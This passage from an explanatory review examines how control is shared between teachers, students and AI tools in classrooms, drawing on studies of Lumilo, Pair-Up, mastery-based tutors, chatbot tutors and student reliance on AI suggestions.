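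Alfredo and colleagues take the three principles from Shneiderman and treat safety as largely about data. Designers should be open about what data a system collects, involve people in decisions about sharing it, and limit who can see it. A reliable system gives the accurate information its users expect. Since no predictive model is always right, designers also have to plan for errors. One system in the review let students correct labels the AI had got wrong.

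The conditions also apply to people. A teacher who leaves the class's marks open on a shared screen creates a safety problem, and a teacher who would mark the same essay differently on Monday and Friday is unreliable.

Only 54% of the 108 papers in the review discussed any of the principles. Reliability came up in 37%, safety in 35% and trustworthiness in 25%. The review selected papers that involved teachers, students or other stakeholders, so other papers in the field may well discuss these principles less often.

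Trustworthiness is the hardest condition to define. Alfredo and colleagues call a system trustworthy when its users have confidence in it, but people can have confidence in a bad system. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude that affects how much people rely on automation. As Farooq and colleagues summarise that account, reliance is appropriate when trust matches what the system can do. A school applying this condition would therefore need evidence of the system's performance as well as its users' confidence.

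For the same reason, trust alone is a poor criterion for choosing what to automate. In one study that Alfredo and colleagues cite, teachers tended to trust a system when its data matched their expectations. A school that automated whatever its teachers trusted could end up with software that mostly repeats what they already think. Trust also depends on what the system is compared with. Learners in another study trusted automated feedback more than peer feedback, while teachers elsewhere trusted an AI system less than advice from colleagues.

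In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents in everyday life and work, people who trusted an agent more also wanted it to do more. The survey doesn't show that they were right to want this. Many respondents wanted AI to do much of a task but still wanted to review the work or keep control of consequential decisions.

### What educators say when asked

In June 2025, 61 mathematics educators from 22 US states met for two days to work out what they wanted from AI tools. Demszky, Mah and Higgins chose them from more than 300 applicants to get a mix of roles, schools and attitudes to AI (*Practitioner Voices Summit*, 2026). Fifty were classroom teachers, and the rest were school or district leaders, instructional specialists and consultants.

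On the first day, the participants discussed their values, heard short talks on how language models work, and tried ChatGPT in small groups on a teaching problem of their choice. On the second day, each had ten minutes to draft a rubric for evaluating AI tools, describing good and bad performance on each criterion. They then revised it with a partner and discussed it in groups. The researchers collected rubrics from 55 people and sorted the 211 criteria into 18 categories. The table lists some of these categories and the number of people who mentioned each.

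| What the tool should do | People (of 55) |
|---|---|
| Cite sources, give reasons and admit uncertainty | 27 |
| Be accurate and follow the prompt | 26 |
| Be accessible to students with different needs and languages | 26 |
| Adapt to different uses | 24 |
| Take account of the curriculum and the class | 23 |
| Reflect students' cultures and communities | 23 |
| Save time and effort | 20 |
| Leave students to do the hard thinking | 20 |
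| Avoid stereotypes and treat groups fairly | 16 |
| Let teachers approve, edit and steer | 8 |
| Protect data | 1 |

The top category, "trustworthiness and transparency", consists mostly of things a teacher can check. One participant wanted a tool that "openly says 'I don't know' somewhat frequently".

Most of the seven criteria appear in some form, but none of the 18 categories covers the stakes of a decision or who is accountable for it. This may be because the groups were testing a chatbot on their own teaching problems, not deciding who should pass. The low number for teacher control may understate how much it mattered to the groups. Demszky and colleagues think other criteria often implied it, and the exercise already assumed that an educator was evaluating the tool.

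Some of the criteria conflict. Participants wanted material tailored to each student and also wanted fair treatment, but if all 28 algebra students get different problems, it is harder to tell whether they got an equal chance. They wanted tools they could adjust in detail, but also tools that saved time. In one recorded discussion, a teacher complained that ChatGPT had invented the wages in a problem about men's and women's pay in Mexico. A colleague suggested asking it for sources. That helped a little, but the teacher thought it should have provided them without being asked. Participants' standards also exceeded what the tools could do; one rubric required accurate mathematics 100% of the time.

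Only six of the 211 criteria (3%) were about AI helping teachers improve their teaching. Some participants feared that teachers who never plan lessons themselves may lose the ability to judge a plan. The concern about learning by making decisions therefore applies to teachers as well as students.

On a five-point scale of scepticism about AI, 74% of the participants chose one of the two least sceptical ratings. Several said the work on the rubrics felt rushed. Demszky and colleagues recommend treating the criteria as a starting point.

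Farooq and colleagues asked 13 teachers which tasks they would give to AI. Nine accepted AI drafts of lesson plans or substantial help with them, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives. Eleven did not use AI to encourage students or support them emotionally. Those willing to let AI mark students' work insisted on giving it a rubric or marking criteria.

Farooq and colleagues explain most of these choices by whether the teacher had an outside standard, such as a textbook or rubric, and could check the output against it. This explains the choice about learning objectives, since a teacher who handed those over would have little left to check the lesson plan against. But several government-school teachers marked quizzes themselves even though they could have checked the AI's marks against answer keys, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's effort. The study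 is small, and it records what teachers said they did or would do.

### Which tasks students would hand over

*Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (Dan, 2026) surveyed students in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. Of the 57 who completed the survey, Dan analysed the 44 who used AI at least occasionally for coursework. They rated how much of each of 12 academic tasks AI should do, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant AI doing the task alone. They also rated how much they currently used AI for each task, which Dan took as a measure of how capable they thought AI was at it.

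Students' average ratings place each task in one of four zones. In the "green light" zone, students want AI to do the task and think it can. In the "red light" zone, they think AI can do the task but don't want it to. In the "R&D opportunity" zone, they want AI to do the task but don't think it does it well enough. Tasks in the "low priority" zone have low ratings for both students' desire for automation and AI's perceived ability.

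Five tasks were in the green-light zone: formatting citations, correcting grammar and style, summarising articles, summarising class notes and debugging code. The R&D zone included making study plans, generating flashcards, finding learning resources, writing emails to teaching staff and solving quantitative problems step by step.

Whether students use AI for a task depends on more than whether they think it capable. Dan suggests that they held back from using it for emails mainly because they worried about tone, professionalism and accountability. If so, a more capable model would not change their minds, and "R&D opportunity" is the wrong label for emails. Dropping the students who rarely used AI probably also removed some of those least willing to delegate.

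Still, the results resemble those from Punjab in one respect. Students relied on AI for work they could easily check, such as code, which they could run, and used it less for quantitative problems, where a mistake in the reasoning is hard to spot. Inaccurate information was their most common concern, and in a follow-up survey they asked for links to sources and signs of uncertainty, much as the mathematics educators had. For brainstorming, their main concern was that they would think less critically, which is a reason to do the task themselves even if AI does it well.

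### A hint and a failing grade

Two decisions from the algebra class show how the criteria work together: when to show a hint to a student who is stuck on a step, and whether to fail a student who averages 59% in the course when the pass mark is 60%. The table shows whether each criterion favours human control or automation.

| Criterion | When to show a hint | Whether the student fails the course |
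|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy | Software for spotting repeated errors; the student for knowing what a pause means | Software for adding up marks; the teacher for judging whether the work shows enough algebra |
| Stakes and reversibility | Software: a badly timed hint costs a minute or two | A person: she may have to repeat the course, and a late correction cannot give back the time |
| Knowledge in the room | The student: she knows whether she is thinking or lost | The teacher, student and family: they know about illness or trouble at home |
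| Speed and workload | Software: any of 28 students may need help within seconds | A person: the decision comes once a course and is close for only a few students |
| Consistency and fairness | Software, weakly: everyone gets help after the same number of errors | A fixed rule, strongly: equal marks bring equal results |
| Explaining and answering | Nobody in particular: students seldom ask why a hint appeared | A person: the student and her parents will want reasons and a chance to object |
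| Part of the learning | The student: knowing when to seek help is a skill | Nobody in particular: she can learn to assess her own work but cannot pass herself |

No criterion favours having the teacher decide when to give a hint, so the choice is between the software and the student. The software is fast and detects repeated errors, while the student knows what she is thinking and needs practice in asking for help. Where either can trigger a hint, as in MATHia, the same conflict arises over how many errors the software should wait for. Showing a hint after two errors saves time, while waiting until the fifth gives the student more chances to decide for herself whether to ask.

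For the failing grade, four criteria clearly favour a person and one strongly favours a fixed rule. Suppose two students both have 59%. One missed a month to look after her mother and has done well since. The teacher knows this and would like to pass her. The other may have an equally good reason for her mark but has told nobody. If the teacher passes only the first student, the one who kept quiet fails with the same mark. If the teacher fails both, a student who has probably learned the algebra has to repeat it. Inviting students to explain their circumstances before the decision would help, but some would still say nothing.

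Software can do part of this work without deciding who fails. Under the Commission's draft, a tool that only averages marks for a teacher to consider would be exempt from the high-risk category.

The two decisions are also partly linked. If work completed in the tutoring system counts towards the course grade, the timing of hints could affect whether a student reaches 60%, because it affects how much she completes. The stakes of a hint would then be higher than the table indicates.

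### Why measurement cannot rank the criteria

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate. Measurements can rule out some arrangements. For example, they could show that having the teacher approve every hint delays the hints without improving them.

Most choices do better on one criterion and worse on another. Suppose a school district compares two policies for 100 students just below the pass mark. Under a fixed rule, all 100 fail, including 30 who could have managed the next course. When teachers use their judgement, only 12 of those 30 fail, but 36 students fail while someone with the same marks and similar circumstances passes. If the policies are otherwise equal, judgement prevents 18 mistaken failures but produces 36 unequal results.

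The district should then let teachers use their judgement if it considers one mistaken failure worse than two unequal results, and keep the fixed rule if it considers the two unequal results worse. A larger study could make the three numbers more precise, but it could not show how many unequal results are as bad as one mistaken failure, because that depends on what people value.

Surveys don't determine how to rank the criteria either, although they show what people care about. Data protection appeared in only one of the 55 rubrics, but Demszky and colleagues think participants omitted it because they assumed their districts had already handled it. Data protection would rank last by number of mentions, even if the same educators would refuse to use a tool that failed to protect data.

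## How do teachers and AI share control during a lesson?

A teacher has no time during a lesson to weigh seven criteria before each decision. Designers and the school have already done most of the weighing, and the teacher sees the result as a screen of data, alerts and buttons. Researchers call it co-orchestration when a teacher and software run a lesson together in real time. *Pair-Up* (Yang, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to organise it. The teacher and software can split the work, for example with the software giving hints while the teacher encourages students who want to give up. They can also share a single task, such as choosing who works with whom.

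### From showing data to acting alone

If one of the 28 algebra students is stuck, the software could respond in any of five ways, each taking over a little more of the teacher's work than the one before.

| Step | What the software does | What the teacher has to do | If the teacher is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows data | Displays every student's progress and recent errors | Look through 28 records and work out who is stuck | Nobody notices her |
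| Raises an alert | Puts a warning icon next to her name | Notice the icon, judge whether it is right and choose a response | She waits |
| Recommends | Suggests a classmate who could help her | Compare the suggestion with what they know about both students | She waits |
| Acts unless stopped | Announces the pairing and carries it out after 30 seconds | Spot a bad pairing in time | The pairing goes ahead |
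| Acts alone | Pairs the two at once | Deal with any trouble afterwards | The pairing goes ahead |

Plain data takes the most attention. At three seconds per student, checking a class of 28 takes 84 seconds, so a teacher who did this five times in a 45-minute period would spend seven minutes on it. Alerts save most of that time, but somebody has to choose when they appear. Jin, Jackson and colleagues note in *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (2026) that Lumilo, a research tool, marks a student idle after two minutes, while LiveLab waits five. With the shorter limit, a teacher can learn three minutes sooner that a student has given up, but the tool also flags more students who are working on paper.

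A recommendation saves more time if the teacher accepts it. If the teacher doubts it, it can take longer than an alert because they have to find out why the software chose those two students. The last two steps need no attention from the teacher when the software is right, but the teacher may not discover a mistake until after the students have started working together.

### Lumilo and the value of alerts

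Lumilo is a pair of smart glasses that show a teacher icons floating above students' heads. In *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, Holstein and Aleven (2021) describe how they developed it with teachers. The teachers said they learned a lot from students' faces and posture and needed to keep their eyes on the room. A red question mark means a student probably won't master a skill without help from outside the software. The teacher can then bring up examples of that student's recent errors.

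In an experiment first published in 2018, eight experienced teachers used the glasses in 18 middle school classes, which the researchers randomly assigned to three conditions. In some classes, the teacher had no glasses. In others, the teacher wore a reduced version that could show any student's screen from across the room but gave no alerts. In the rest, the teacher wore the full version. Students took a 15-minute test on solving equations, worked with a tutoring system called Lynnette for two lessons, and took another test. The analysis included the 286 of 343 students who attended every day.

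Students learned most when their teacher had the full version of the glasses. The reduced version accounted for part of the gain, perhaps because the glasses were new or because students worked harder when the teacher could see their screens. The full version's live analysis of students' work added to the gain and led teachers to spend much more time with students who had scored low on the first test. Those students gained more than similar students in the other classes. High scorers did about equally well in all three conditions, so the low scorers didn't catch up at their expense.

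Teachers weighed the alerts against what they knew about their students. During an earlier pilot, Lumilo flagged a seventh-grader as possibly off task. The teacher knew this was out of character, asked how the student was feeling, and heard about a break-up the weekend before. The student got permission to take the day off from mathematics. Software acting alone on the same data might have offered another hint.

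The final test came at the end of the two lessons, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains lasted. Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that they did. Jin and colleagues matched 1.4 million actions by 339 MATHia students with teachers' records of whom they had helped. A teacher's help coincided with learning in the same session but did not predict learning in later ones. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because teachers chose whom to help, and help can look ineffective if it mostly goes to students who find everything hard.

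In the same records, students whom the teacher had helped before were more likely to get help again, even after the researchers accounted for whether they were currently idle or struggling. Idle students got no sustained attention from one session to the next. Yet the nine mathematics teachers whom Jin and colleagues interviewed most often ranked idleness and misuse of the software, such as rapid guessing, as the most urgent alerts. The teachers also said they tried to spread their attention fairly. Jin and colleagues suggest that dashboards should track visits and highlight students the teacher has missed.

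Research on Lumilo 2, Lumilo's successor, will test whether recommendations add anything to alerts. The US Institute of Education Sciences (IES) is funding the project with almost $2 million until June 2027. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes two planned experiments. One compares live data with data that does not update during the lesson. In the other, all teachers get live data, and some also get suggestions about whom to help and how.

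### Pair-Up and the choice of partners

When several students need help at once, a teacher may ask classmates to help them. In *Designing Hybrid Human-AI Orchestration Tools for Individual and Collaborative Activities*, Echeverria, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried out three ways of choosing the pairs before anyone built software for this. They worked with 118 students and three teachers at an American middle school. Under one policy the students decided who needed help and who could give it, under another the teacher decided, and under the third the AI decided.

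In this study, a person behind the scenes played the part of the AI, a common way to test reactions to a system before building it. The results therefore show how people felt about AI control, but cannot show how well an algorithm would choose. The results pointed to a mixture of student, teacher and AI control that could vary with the class, the teacher and what students already knew. That rules out giving any one party complete control, but leaves open who decides when students, teachers and the AI disagree.

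Yang, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) surveyed 54 mathematics teachers using storyboards of ways that teachers and AI might share the work of pairing students. The teachers wanted the AI to propose pairs, explain its proposals and warn them about risky pairs, and they expected this to reduce their workload. But they wanted to keep the final decision. They hesitated to let the AI pair students automatically, even when they were busy, and were reluctant to let it override a pair they had proposed.

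Pair-Up is a tool that teachers run on a tablet or computer while students solve equations. Lawrence and Echeverria (2023), in *How Teachers Conceptualise Shared Control With an AI Co-Orchestration*, analysed its design process, in which 76 middle school mathematics teachers each took part in one to three of six activities. The teachers' comments about sharing control with the tool centred on control, trust, responsibility, efficiency and accuracy.

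While students work alone, the tutoring system estimates their mastery of each skill with Bayesian knowledge tracing. Pair-Up shows the teacher a card for each student, with an icon for idleness, misuse, many errors, many attempts or doing well. It highlights possible "Solvers" in teal and possible "Tutors" in purple. Solvers are students who are making slow progress on particular skills, and Tutors are classmates who can probably help with those skills. The teacher selects one of each, compares their skills side by side and picks an assignment of three equations, or ignores the colours and pairs two other students. The pair splits up when it finishes the assignment or when the teacher ends it.

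The software treats a student as ready to help a classmate when she knows the skill. It has no data on whether she can explain the skill or whether the two students get along.

Yang and colleagues tried Pair-Up with five teachers and 199 students in 11 classes at one school, for two lessons each. Teachers followed its pairing suggestions for 48% of the pairs they formed, though the rate for individual teachers ranged from 23% to 86%. One teacher considered rejecting a suggestion because the two students did not get along. Another sometimes overrode the tool to see how certain students would work together. A third hardly used the suggestions with a class he had taught for a long time, because he considered other things about the students. Teachers also liked to pair friends because they thought friends would talk more.

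Most of these reasons rest on knowledge the software lacks, so a low acceptance rate doesn't mean the algorithm was bad at its part of the job. Nor does it mean the teachers chose better, because the trial was exploratory and did not test whether suggested pairs learned more than the teachers' own. In both kinds of pair, a good match may not have been enough. Only 13% of what students did in their chats involved explaining or reasoning, and the rest was mostly greetings, technical questions and passing on answers.

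Teachers may also have overlooked some students who needed a partner. The 20 students who never got one made errors on 23% of steps when working alone, compared with 15% for everyone else. They also seemed slower, though that difference is statistically weak. Some may have preferred to work alone or gotten help from the teacher instead. But a suggestion in Pair-Up helps a student only if the teacher acts on it, and a busy teacher can overlook a highlighted card.

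Two of the five teachers wanted more automation, with the software forming all the pairs and the teacher only reviewing and confirming them. Teachers would still make the final decision. Letting the software go ahead unless the teacher vetoes a pair within 30 seconds would be riskier. Teachers wearing Lumilo spent about 24 seconds per visit on average, so a single longer conversation could outlast the veto period.

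Responsibility understandably came up in the design work, even though the software would do much of the choosing. A teacher who accepts a suggested pair has to answer for it, just as with a proposed grade, for example if one student spends the lesson mocking the other.

### When the tutor says "wait" and the teacher says "go on"

The mastery rule can keep a student from moving on when the teacher needs the whole class to finish the unit by Friday. Holstein and Aleven say such conflicts arise because the software doesn't typically coordinate with teachers about pace.

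When a student is close to mastering a skill, the software's choice to keep her practicing is easier to defend than moving her on. With the standard values used earlier, an algebra student who has solved two equations and then made an error has an estimated mastery of 0.48. Two more correct answers would raise it to about 0.98, above the 0.95 cutoff. At three minutes per problem, moving her on now would save six minutes, which is too little to justify skipping the practice if she needs the skill in every later unit.

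The teacher is right to stop the practice, however, if the student has worked 20 problems and the estimate is still below 0.5. Five more problems of the same kind would take another 15 minutes and probably wouldn't help, though the student will still need to learn the skill in another way. The teacher also has good reason to stop when the skill matters little later in the course, or when the student couldn't follow tomorrow's class discussion without having seen the new topic.

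The number of students matters too. If three students are behind on Friday, the teacher can move them and arrange extra help. If 15 of the 28 are behind, the schedule is probably too fast, and moving everybody on would hide this. One teacher whom Jin and colleagues interviewed similarly took a screen full of idle signals as a sign that the lesson was flawed.

Ritter and Fancsali found that students make more errors after a teacher moves them. This supports letting the software decide when students move, but less strongly than it first appears, because the students whom teachers move are often already struggling and some would have made more errors anyway.

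Holstein and colleagues suggest that software could help teachers judge when pushing a student ahead would do the least harm. In the algebra class, the software might also schedule the missed practice for the following week. The teacher would still decide what happens on Friday, but the student would get another chance to practice the skill.

### Generative tutors: control before and after the lesson

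When 28 students each use a generative tutor, a teacher cannot follow all 28 conversations as they happen. Approving every message, as the human tutors did with LearnLM, would take a tutor's full attention. Teachers therefore exercise most of their control through the settings they choose beforehand and what they inspect afterwards.

In the classroom tool that Liu and colleagues studied, settings gave teachers partial control over how deeply students thought. Besides forbidding direct answers, teachers could write a "finish line" into the prompt, such as asking the student to give two reasons and compare them. Liu and colleagues rated the depth of students' thinking on a four-level scale and found that a finish line narrowed the gap between what teachers intended and what students did by 0.22 levels. When teachers aimed for the third level, which calls for strategic thinking, almost half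 of the conversations still fell short.

Other settings control what the software may do with information about students. For *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, 15 educators from one American city, including teachers, school leaders and homeschooling parents, designed imaginary AI tools to help students explore careers. Suppose a student asks a chatbot three questions about nursing. The inference setting controls whether the software may conclude that she is interested in nursing. Persistence controls whether it keeps that conclusion next year, and disclosure controls who can see it, such as the student, her counsellor or her parents. The educators also wanted to specify what the people who saw the information would do with it.

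People wanted different things from AI depending on the student's age and the decision at hand. A district leader did not want AI to pigeonhole kindergartners or third-graders. A counsellor helping older students plan their courses wanted AI to connect the students' interests with what the school offered. One parent described a student who found algebra "kind of bumpy" but did very well in geometry, and wanted teachers to share such observations across subjects and years. Sharing them could be useful, but a combined record might reduce them to "average at mathematics".

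The educators had trouble turning their needs into settings. In early sessions, they could explain what their students needed, but many knew only a few uses of AI and could not say what they wanted to control. The researchers eventually showed them a video of possible features and compared an AI system to a restaurant, where customers, servers and kitchen staff depend on one another. If a school only gives teachers a page of options, most of them may not use it. The study produced only whiteboard designs, so it doesn't show how the settings would work with students.

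A teacher could read students' chats with the AI after the lesson, but that takes a long time and may make students afraid to ask questions. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which one AI talks with the student and a second summarises the session for the instructor. The summary describes what the student was trying to do and where she struggled, sorts her requests into planning, monitoring and improving her work, and lists possible risks, such as relying on direct answers. By default, the instructor does not see the chat itself.

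Six university instructors tried the dashboard with 230 real sessions from a programming course. On a five-point scale, they gave it an average of 4.67 for saving time, 4.17 for acceptable privacy and 4.00 for trustworthiness. These are first impressions after about half an hour, and they don't show that the summaries were accurate. An instructor who sees "relies on direct answers" but not the chat can't tell whether the student was copying or checking her own solution. Hiding the chat protects the student's privacy but makes a mistaken summary harder to correct. One remedy would be to let the student read the summary first and attach the relevant part of the chat if she disagrees.

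### Do more controls mean more work?

Settings, alerts and summaries take time, and a teacher with 28 students might reasonably prefer software that works without setup or monitoring. Four of the 20 teachers who joined Liu and colleagues' pilot never used the tool in class.

How much work a control adds depends largely on when the teacher uses it. A teacher who spends ten minutes writing a prompt before the lesson spends about 21 seconds per student in a class of 28, and less if they reuse the prompt. Reading all 28 chats afterwards, at two minutes each, takes 56 minutes. It would make sense to spend the time on the prompt and then read only a few chats, including some that the software did not flag.

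A control can even save the teacher time during the lesson. One teacher who used Pair-Up on a tablet said that pairing students was quick, whereas helping them in a normal class might take five minutes. He thought sitting at a desktop computer would have taken him away from managing the class. A special education teacher who used a desktop found her class harder to manage than usual, although her students' needs may also have contributed.

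Teachers seem to be good at ignoring AI suggestions that don't help them. *AI-Powered K-12 Instruction* (Liu, 2026) studied optional next steps, such as making a worksheet, that an AI assistant offered teachers in chats. Teachers took up a suggestion more often when it produced something they could use immediately and saved them effort, and they could skip the rest without consequence. The case against teacher controls is strongest when students have to wait for the teacher's answer, so designers should keep such controls for decisions where a wrong default would do more harm than the wait.

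## How much control should students have over the system?

A student has only her own screen to watch, so she has time for decisions that a teacher with 28 students can't make for each of them. But a beginner in algebra can't easily tell which problem would teach her the most, and she may prefer one she can already solve.

A student won't learn to choose tasks well if the software always chooses for her. Self-regulated learning means planning, checking and adjusting one's own study, which students have to do whenever no teacher or program directs them. Students learn to direct their own study by choosing tasks, but they already need that skill to choose well. Corbalan, van Merriënboer and Kicken call this the "self-directed learning paradox" in *Shared Control Over Task Selection*. As a possible way out, they discuss shared control, in which the system picks a few suitable tasks and the student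 chooses one.

### Choosing the next problem

*Selecting Learning Tasks* (Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer, 2008) tested this arrangement with 55 first-year students in Dutch vocational health courses. The students used a simulator to solve problems in dietetics, such as how smoking affects body weight. For about half of them, the program adapted the difficulty and built-in support to the student. Each of the others got tasks the program had chosen for somebody else. In both groups, some students received one task at a time and others chose from three.

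Students with adapted tasks scored higher on a test a week later (about 13.6 points out of 17, compared with 12.0). Choice did not significantly affect scores. Students who could choose reported slightly more effort in learning (4.5 compared with 4.1 on a seven-point scale), but they did not find the tasks more interesting. The study's measure of "task involvement" rose with choice, but it combines test scores with reported effort, so it can rise even when students learn no more.

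The choice was also very limited, because the three tasks were equally difficult and differed only in details such as the age and habits of the person in the problem. Students could hardly choose badly, but they got no practice in judging what they needed to learn. With only 12 to 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on scores.

Long and Aleven offered a more meaningful choice in Lynnette, the equation tutor used in the Lumilo experiment. Their 2016 study included 294 students from five middle schools. In one version, the software chose every problem. In the other, students chose the type of equation and how long to practice it, and the software picked the specific problem. This version also taught students to stop practicing a type once they had mastered it. It gave them stars for choosing unmastered types, commented on each choice, and had them review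 their choices after every fifth problem.

The students chose well. On average, only 1.4% of the problems they selected were of a type they had already mastered. In an earlier study, where students could not see the software's estimates of their mastery, the figure was 34%. At that rate, students in the algebra class would spend about 15 minutes of a 45-minute period on types of problems they had already mastered.

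Students who shared control also improved more on the equation test, by 0.30 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and researchers usually consider a difference of 0.2 small.) However, most students had scored close to the maximum beforehand, so they had little room to improve. Among the lower-scoring half, the advantage was 0.37 standard deviations, but this result fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

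Both groups practiced nearly the same problems, so better problems can't explain the advantage. Long and Aleven suggest that the messages and reviews made students think more about their learning. Only the students who had a choice got these features, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choice from the effect of the features. When the researchers removed the features for two lessons on harder equations, students with shared control learned no more than the others.

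Neither experiment gives much reason to expect that choice alone will raise test scores. But the experiments do suggest that students can make part of the decision without obvious harm if all the options are suitable, or if students can see what they have already mastered. Students may still differ in how they use a choice. *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners* describes four patterns of use among 98 fifth-graders who set the difficulty to easy, medium or hard while the software selected the problems.

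### Asking for help

Control over help is harder to share because help can do the student's work for her. If only the student can trigger a hint, she may never ask for one, or she may keep clicking until a hint gives her the answer, which MATHia allows. Researchers call such clicking "gaming the system", which means getting steps right by exploiting features meant to support learning. Software that has sole control over hints may interrupt a student who is about to solve the problem herself.

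A third possibility is support that fades as the student improves. The dietetics program had five levels of support, from a fully worked and explained example, through partly solved problems, to a problem with no support. After each task, the program measured the student's competence, the student rated how much effort the task had taken, and the program subtracted the effort rating from the competence score. A student with a competence of 5 and an effort rating of 2 moved three levels towards less support, while one with those figures reversed moved three levels towards more. Students had to solve an unsupported problem before going on to harder ones.

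Fading matters because help that is useful to one student can be a nuisance to another. Corbalan and colleagues cite research in which explanations helped beginners but not experienced learners, who had to read them before finding out they didn't need them.

The dietetics students influenced how quickly their support faded, but nobody told them. A student who knew the rule could have kept her support indefinitely by rating every task as exhausting. Telling students such rules therefore makes gaming easier, but students who don't know them can't use their influence deliberately. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also warns that students with full control over help may loosen the limits until they get something close to a direct answer.

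### Chatbots with and without limits

A general-purpose chatbot makes gaming very easy because a student can paste in a problem and get a complete solution. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when students have this option in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). Nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They were in ninth to eleventh grade and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

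Some students practiced with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints that teachers had designed instead of solutions. The rest had no AI. During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. Students then took a test on their own, and those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI.

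GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that its users did no better on the test than students who had practiced without AI. A teacher who looked only at the practice grades would have thought GPT Tutor a great success. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Hamsa Bastani teaches.

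Students in both AI groups decided when to ask for help, but GPT Tutor limited the help they could get. It both withheld solutions and drew on teachers' knowledge of the problems, so the trial can't show which mattered more. A school that only told a chatbot not to give answers would leave out the teachers' knowledge.

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Stefanos Poulidis later studied whether students should be able to request help whenever they like. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes their 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess students. All the students received automatic tips at key moments in training games, and half could also press a button for more help, including the best next move. Students without the button improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who had it.

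Students' use of the help button grew from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last. The learning loss came from requests on problems that were difficult but within the student's reach, while requests on very easy or very hard problems had little effect. Many students knew they were relying on the button too much but kept pressing it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained weeks later.

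This is strong evidence against giving students unlimited access to answers, but weaker evidence against hints on request. The button could reveal the best move, so a button that only pointed out a threatened piece might have done less harm. Students who had the button also played 24% fewer training games, so less practice may explain part of the gap.

### Why unrestricted AI sometimes helps

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT could improve learning. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, the advantage was 3.9 points, with weaker evidence that it wasn't due to chance.

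Most of the students who used ChatGPT worked with it, mainly by having it explain concepts, but 9% of users had it do the work for them. Graders rated that 9%'s essays much higher than those of students without AI, but the advantage disappeared when everyone wrote another essay a week later without help. This fits the Turkish results, though the group was only about six people, and they chose for themselves how to use the AI.

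The fixed study time may also explain why the results were better than in Turkey. A student in the experiment who saved ten minutes on writing had little to do except read more, whereas a student at home could stop working. Contractor and Reyes warn that their findings don't show that widespread use of AI will increase learning overall. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them.

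Contractor and Reyes also identified six experiments in which researchers steered students towards a particular way of using the same AI tool. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of these, the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor's users scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than GPT Base's. Requiring students to take notes helped in another. Written guidance helped in one experiment, but in another it reduced how often students pasted in questions without improving their exam scores. Advice alone therefore seems less dependable than a tool that makes poor use difficult.

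### Making students think first

Limits on answers don't help when the AI's suggestions are wrong. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems, each with a suggestion from a chatbot. Six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Students who knew more about programming rejected fewer of the good suggestions. But nothing measured beforehand, including knowledge of AI and worries about trusting it, significantly predicted who would follow the bad suggestions.

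Students who followed more of the bad suggestions trusted the chatbot more afterwards and were more satisfied with it. The study is too small to rule out weaker links with other traits. Still, it suggests that a school choosing a tutor by student satisfaction ratings could favour one whose mistakes students hadn't noticed.

One remedy is to make students give a reason before they accept a suggestion. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tried this in a data science course. Students wrote a short proposal, and a language model suggested eight revisions, four of them sound and four with flaws such as an invented theory with fictitious references. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to explain each decision in writing.

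Students who had to explain their decisions accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for other students. Both groups accepted similar shares of the sound suggestions (86% and 81%). An on-screen notice warned everyone that AI can make mistakes, but it was not enough to stop students from accepting many of the flawed suggestions.

Students did not always think hard about the reasons they wrote. Many who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote something like "it's reasonable", and some gave the same few words for every rejection. Students who didn't simply accept everything typically took about five minutes with the writing requirement, compared with two minutes without it. The experiment covered a single activity and did not test whether students later became better writers or better judges of AI.

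In the algebra class, it would make sense to require a written reason before a student replaces her own method with one the AI suggests. Requiring a reason before every hint would make much less sense, because students who are stuck might stop asking. Knowledge at Wharton proposes a 30-second wait for hints or a limit on requests per session. A student who asks for ten hints in a period would spend five minutes waiting, which would help little if she has no idea how to begin. The software could instead require one attempt at the step before it offers a hint. The chess experiment tested none of these measures.

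### Seeing and correcting the estimate

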